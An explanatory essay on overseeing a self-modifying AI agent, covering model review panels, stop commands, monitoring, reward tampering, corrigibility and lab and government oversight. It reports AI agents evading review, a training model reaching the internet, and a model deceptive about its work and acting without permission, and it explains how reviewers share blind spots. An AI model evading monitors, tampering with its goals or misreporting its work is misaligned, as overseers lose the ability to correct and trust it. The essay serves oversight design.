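Ouroboros lets models approve changes and gives a person the power to stop the agent. This is faster than having a person approve each change, and a panel of models reads the hundredth edit of the day as carefully as the first. The main weakness is that the reviewers may share mistakes with one another or with the agent. Suppose each of three models misses 10% of harmful changes, and any one of them can block a change. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1³ = 0.1% of harmful changes. But if half of each model's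 misses come from a blind spot that all three share, at least 5% get through, at least fifty times as many.

Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that model reviewers can share blind spots with the agent, and Gong and colleagues warn that using a different verifier does not guarantee independence. Pu and colleagues cite research in which some exploits by AI research agents survived review by a separate panel with no members in common. In the same research, agents with an explicit goal of evading review adapted to detailed feedback without retraining.

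The power to stop the agent helps only if someone notices a problem in time. OpenAI has published some of its response times. When a model in training reached the live internet in September 2026, monitoring software flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Once they give the order, a central control stops further output from research models within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

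These times are short enough to interrupt an attack that takes days. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through its new monitors, the monitors raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents had entered the company's systems. The test favoured the monitors, because the developers already knew what had happened. The billing agent's faulty tool could send five refunds in under a minute, before anyone had read the first alert, so the firm would still need a spending cap. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

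The remaining option is to let changes skip human review only if they tighten the agent's restrictions, as Soni's system does for policy rules. People then spend their time on changes that give the agent more freedom, which are usually the ones that matter most. But a program has to recognize which changes are stricter, which is easy for a payment limit and hard for a rewritten refund tool.

Two of Hope's own repairs show the difficulty. After people noticed that the agent sometimes sent the same message twice, Hope added a guard against exact duplicates. This looks like tightening, but the guard might also block a message that someone wanted repeated. Hope's deep reviews of itself also kept failing because they contained more text than the model could take, so Hope rewrote the program that selects the material so that it keeps files connected to many others. That repair changed no permissions,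 but it changed what the reviewing model reads, and the review might now miss a safety check in a file with few connections.

A mixture seems better than any of the three alone. The billing firm could require a person's approval for any change that affects permissions, payment code, tests, logging or the selection of material for review. Models could approve the rest within a fixed budget, and the person could read a random sample of what they accepted. If a tenth of the changes needed a person's approval and the sample covered another tenth, the work would take about an hour a day at Hope's pace. The firm would still need a reliable way to sort the changes, and the agent must not control it.

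### Ability and incentive

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but with enough versions and time it may find a way around them. Permissions don't affect what it would do then, so an owner would also like the agent to have no reason to tamper with its controls.

Tom Everitt and co-authors studied this in 2016, in a mathematical paper on agents that can change their own goals. Suppose the billing agent's goal is to pay refunds correctly, and it expects to score 0.8 out of 1 by working normally. It could instead adopt a new goal that always scores 1, after which it would neglect refunds and score 0.1 by the old goal. What it does depends on how it values the future:

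- If it uses whatever goal it will have by then, it compares 1 with 0.8 and changes the goal.
- If it uses its present goal and predicts how the change would affect its behaviour, it compares 0.1 with 0.8 and leaves the goal alone.
- If it uses its present goal but ignores how the change would affect its behaviour, it sees no reason to avoid the change and may make it by accident.

Everitt and co-authors concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent predicts the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present goal. In 2021, Everitt and different co-authors extended this kind of analysis to reward tampering, in which an agent raises its reward without doing the intended task. An agent might alter the program that calculates the reward, or feed that program false information. They set out design principles that remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering.

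These results describe idealised agents with an exactly stated goal. A language model has no such statement for its owner to inspect, so the billing firm cannot check whether its agent meets the conditions. The safe agent in the example also has a reason to resist an owner who wants to correct its goal, because it judges every change by the goal it has now. Pu and colleagues distinguish human control, which means that authorised people can inspect, interrupt and correct a system, from corrigibility, which means that the system cooperates with correction. A stop command that works outside the agent gives people some control over an uncooperative agent, but it doesn't make the agent corrigible.

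Good behaviour under strict permissions does not show that an agent's aims are good. If the broker blocks every forbidden payment, the agent's payment record will be clean whether its aims are good or bad, so the record gives the firm no evidence about those aims. Refused requests are more informative, but an agent may not make requests that it expects to be refused.

This matters most when the firm is considering relaxing a limit. A year without an unauthorised payment may show only that the broker works. Better evidence comes from tests that give the agent what looks like a chance to misbehave but is secretly harmless. These tests don't work if the agent recognises them. OpenAI recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and set a rate at which they will stop the work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

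OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests of this general kind. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it did so because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. A good score on the same tests would have been weaker evidence, since the tests might have missed something.

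### What laboratories and governments do

Companies that use AI models to develop their next models face the same questions on a larger scale. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, so they have the usual weaknesses of a model judge, but rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

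OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, recommends that a company produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for what it does) on its most advanced models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

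Under the guidelines, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and for any incident, and that this would count in their performance reviews. An alert that nobody acknowledged in time would pause the run automatically. These are sensible safeguards against habitual approval, because busy people would have a personal reason to read the safety case, and a missed alert would not leave the run going.

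The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each stage, from training to employee use to public release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

Anthropic has put more emphasis on outside evaluators and waiting periods. It already works with evaluators who have access inside the company, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). It also plans to try waiting 14 days after training an advanced model before using it in research on later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants US law to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his proposals, which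 include a wait of 60 to 90 days, evaluators with "employee-like access", and government power to block models that fail independent safety tests.

A waiting period gives people time to examine a new model, but it would do little about an agent that rewrites its own harness. Hope averaged about 94 self-modification commits every 14 days, or about 400 every 60 days. None of them required training a new model, so a waiting period that begins when training ends would not cover them. To cover such agents, the rule would also have to apply to harness changes, perhaps only those that add permissions or alter the agent's evaluation.

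Few of these measures were legal requirements by early December 2026. In September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls and outside auditors. US legislation had largely stalled, although Stanton expected that to change after the Democrats take control of Congress in January (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Some lawmakers consider all this too weak, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

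California and the European Union already have laws on advanced models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies them. It covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally, where the risk is that they could get around oversight. That last case is closest to the subject here, but the framework covers OpenAI's models, not the harness that a billing firm builds around one.

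### Checks on the owner

The design relies on the owner to use the final authority well. But an owner may raise the payment limit by mistake, choose the setting that skips the wider review, or approve a change without reading it. A dishonest owner could tell the agent to pay refunds to a friend. Strong control over the agent makes this easier, because an obedient agent also carries out bad orders.

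One possible check is to let the agent refuse some requests, such as a payment that looks fraudulent, and report them to an auditor. It should not be able to refuse a shutdown or a rollback, because an agent with faulty judgement could then keep itself running. Hope's constitution makes a similar distinction.

Other people are a better check. The billing firm could let any one of several employees stop the agent, since a mistaken stop only delays some refunds. Restarting it, loosening the root policy or issuing a new key could require two people. A firm with one employee cannot require a second person, but it could ask the payment provider to enforce the spending cap and wait two days before raising it. The delay would give the owner time to reconsider and would slow an intruder using the owner's account.

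None of this stops two employees who collude. To stop them, someone outside the firm has to be able to read the log and the provider's records without asking the owner's permission each time.

The large laboratories have the same weakness. The managers who can veto an OpenAI training run all work for OpenAI. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company has also proposed limits on model capability, based partly on how well models predict text, but that outsiders cannot verify its published figures because they come from internal code. Embedded evaluators can see much more, but those whom a company invites voluntarily depend on it for continued access and might hesitate to publish something damaging. A legal right of access would reduce this dependence. Amodei himself argues that large technology companies should not be trusted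 to regulate themselves, and that one company breaking its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

The people an agent affects usually have the least control over it. About 3,600 people talked with Hope, and they could report faults and suggest changes, but only the operator could use the stop command. A billing customer is in a similar position and may learn of a fault only from a bank statement. Amodei proposes that companies remain liable for harm under ordinary law even when they have followed every new safety rule. The customer could then seek compensation without having to show that the owner broke one of those rules.
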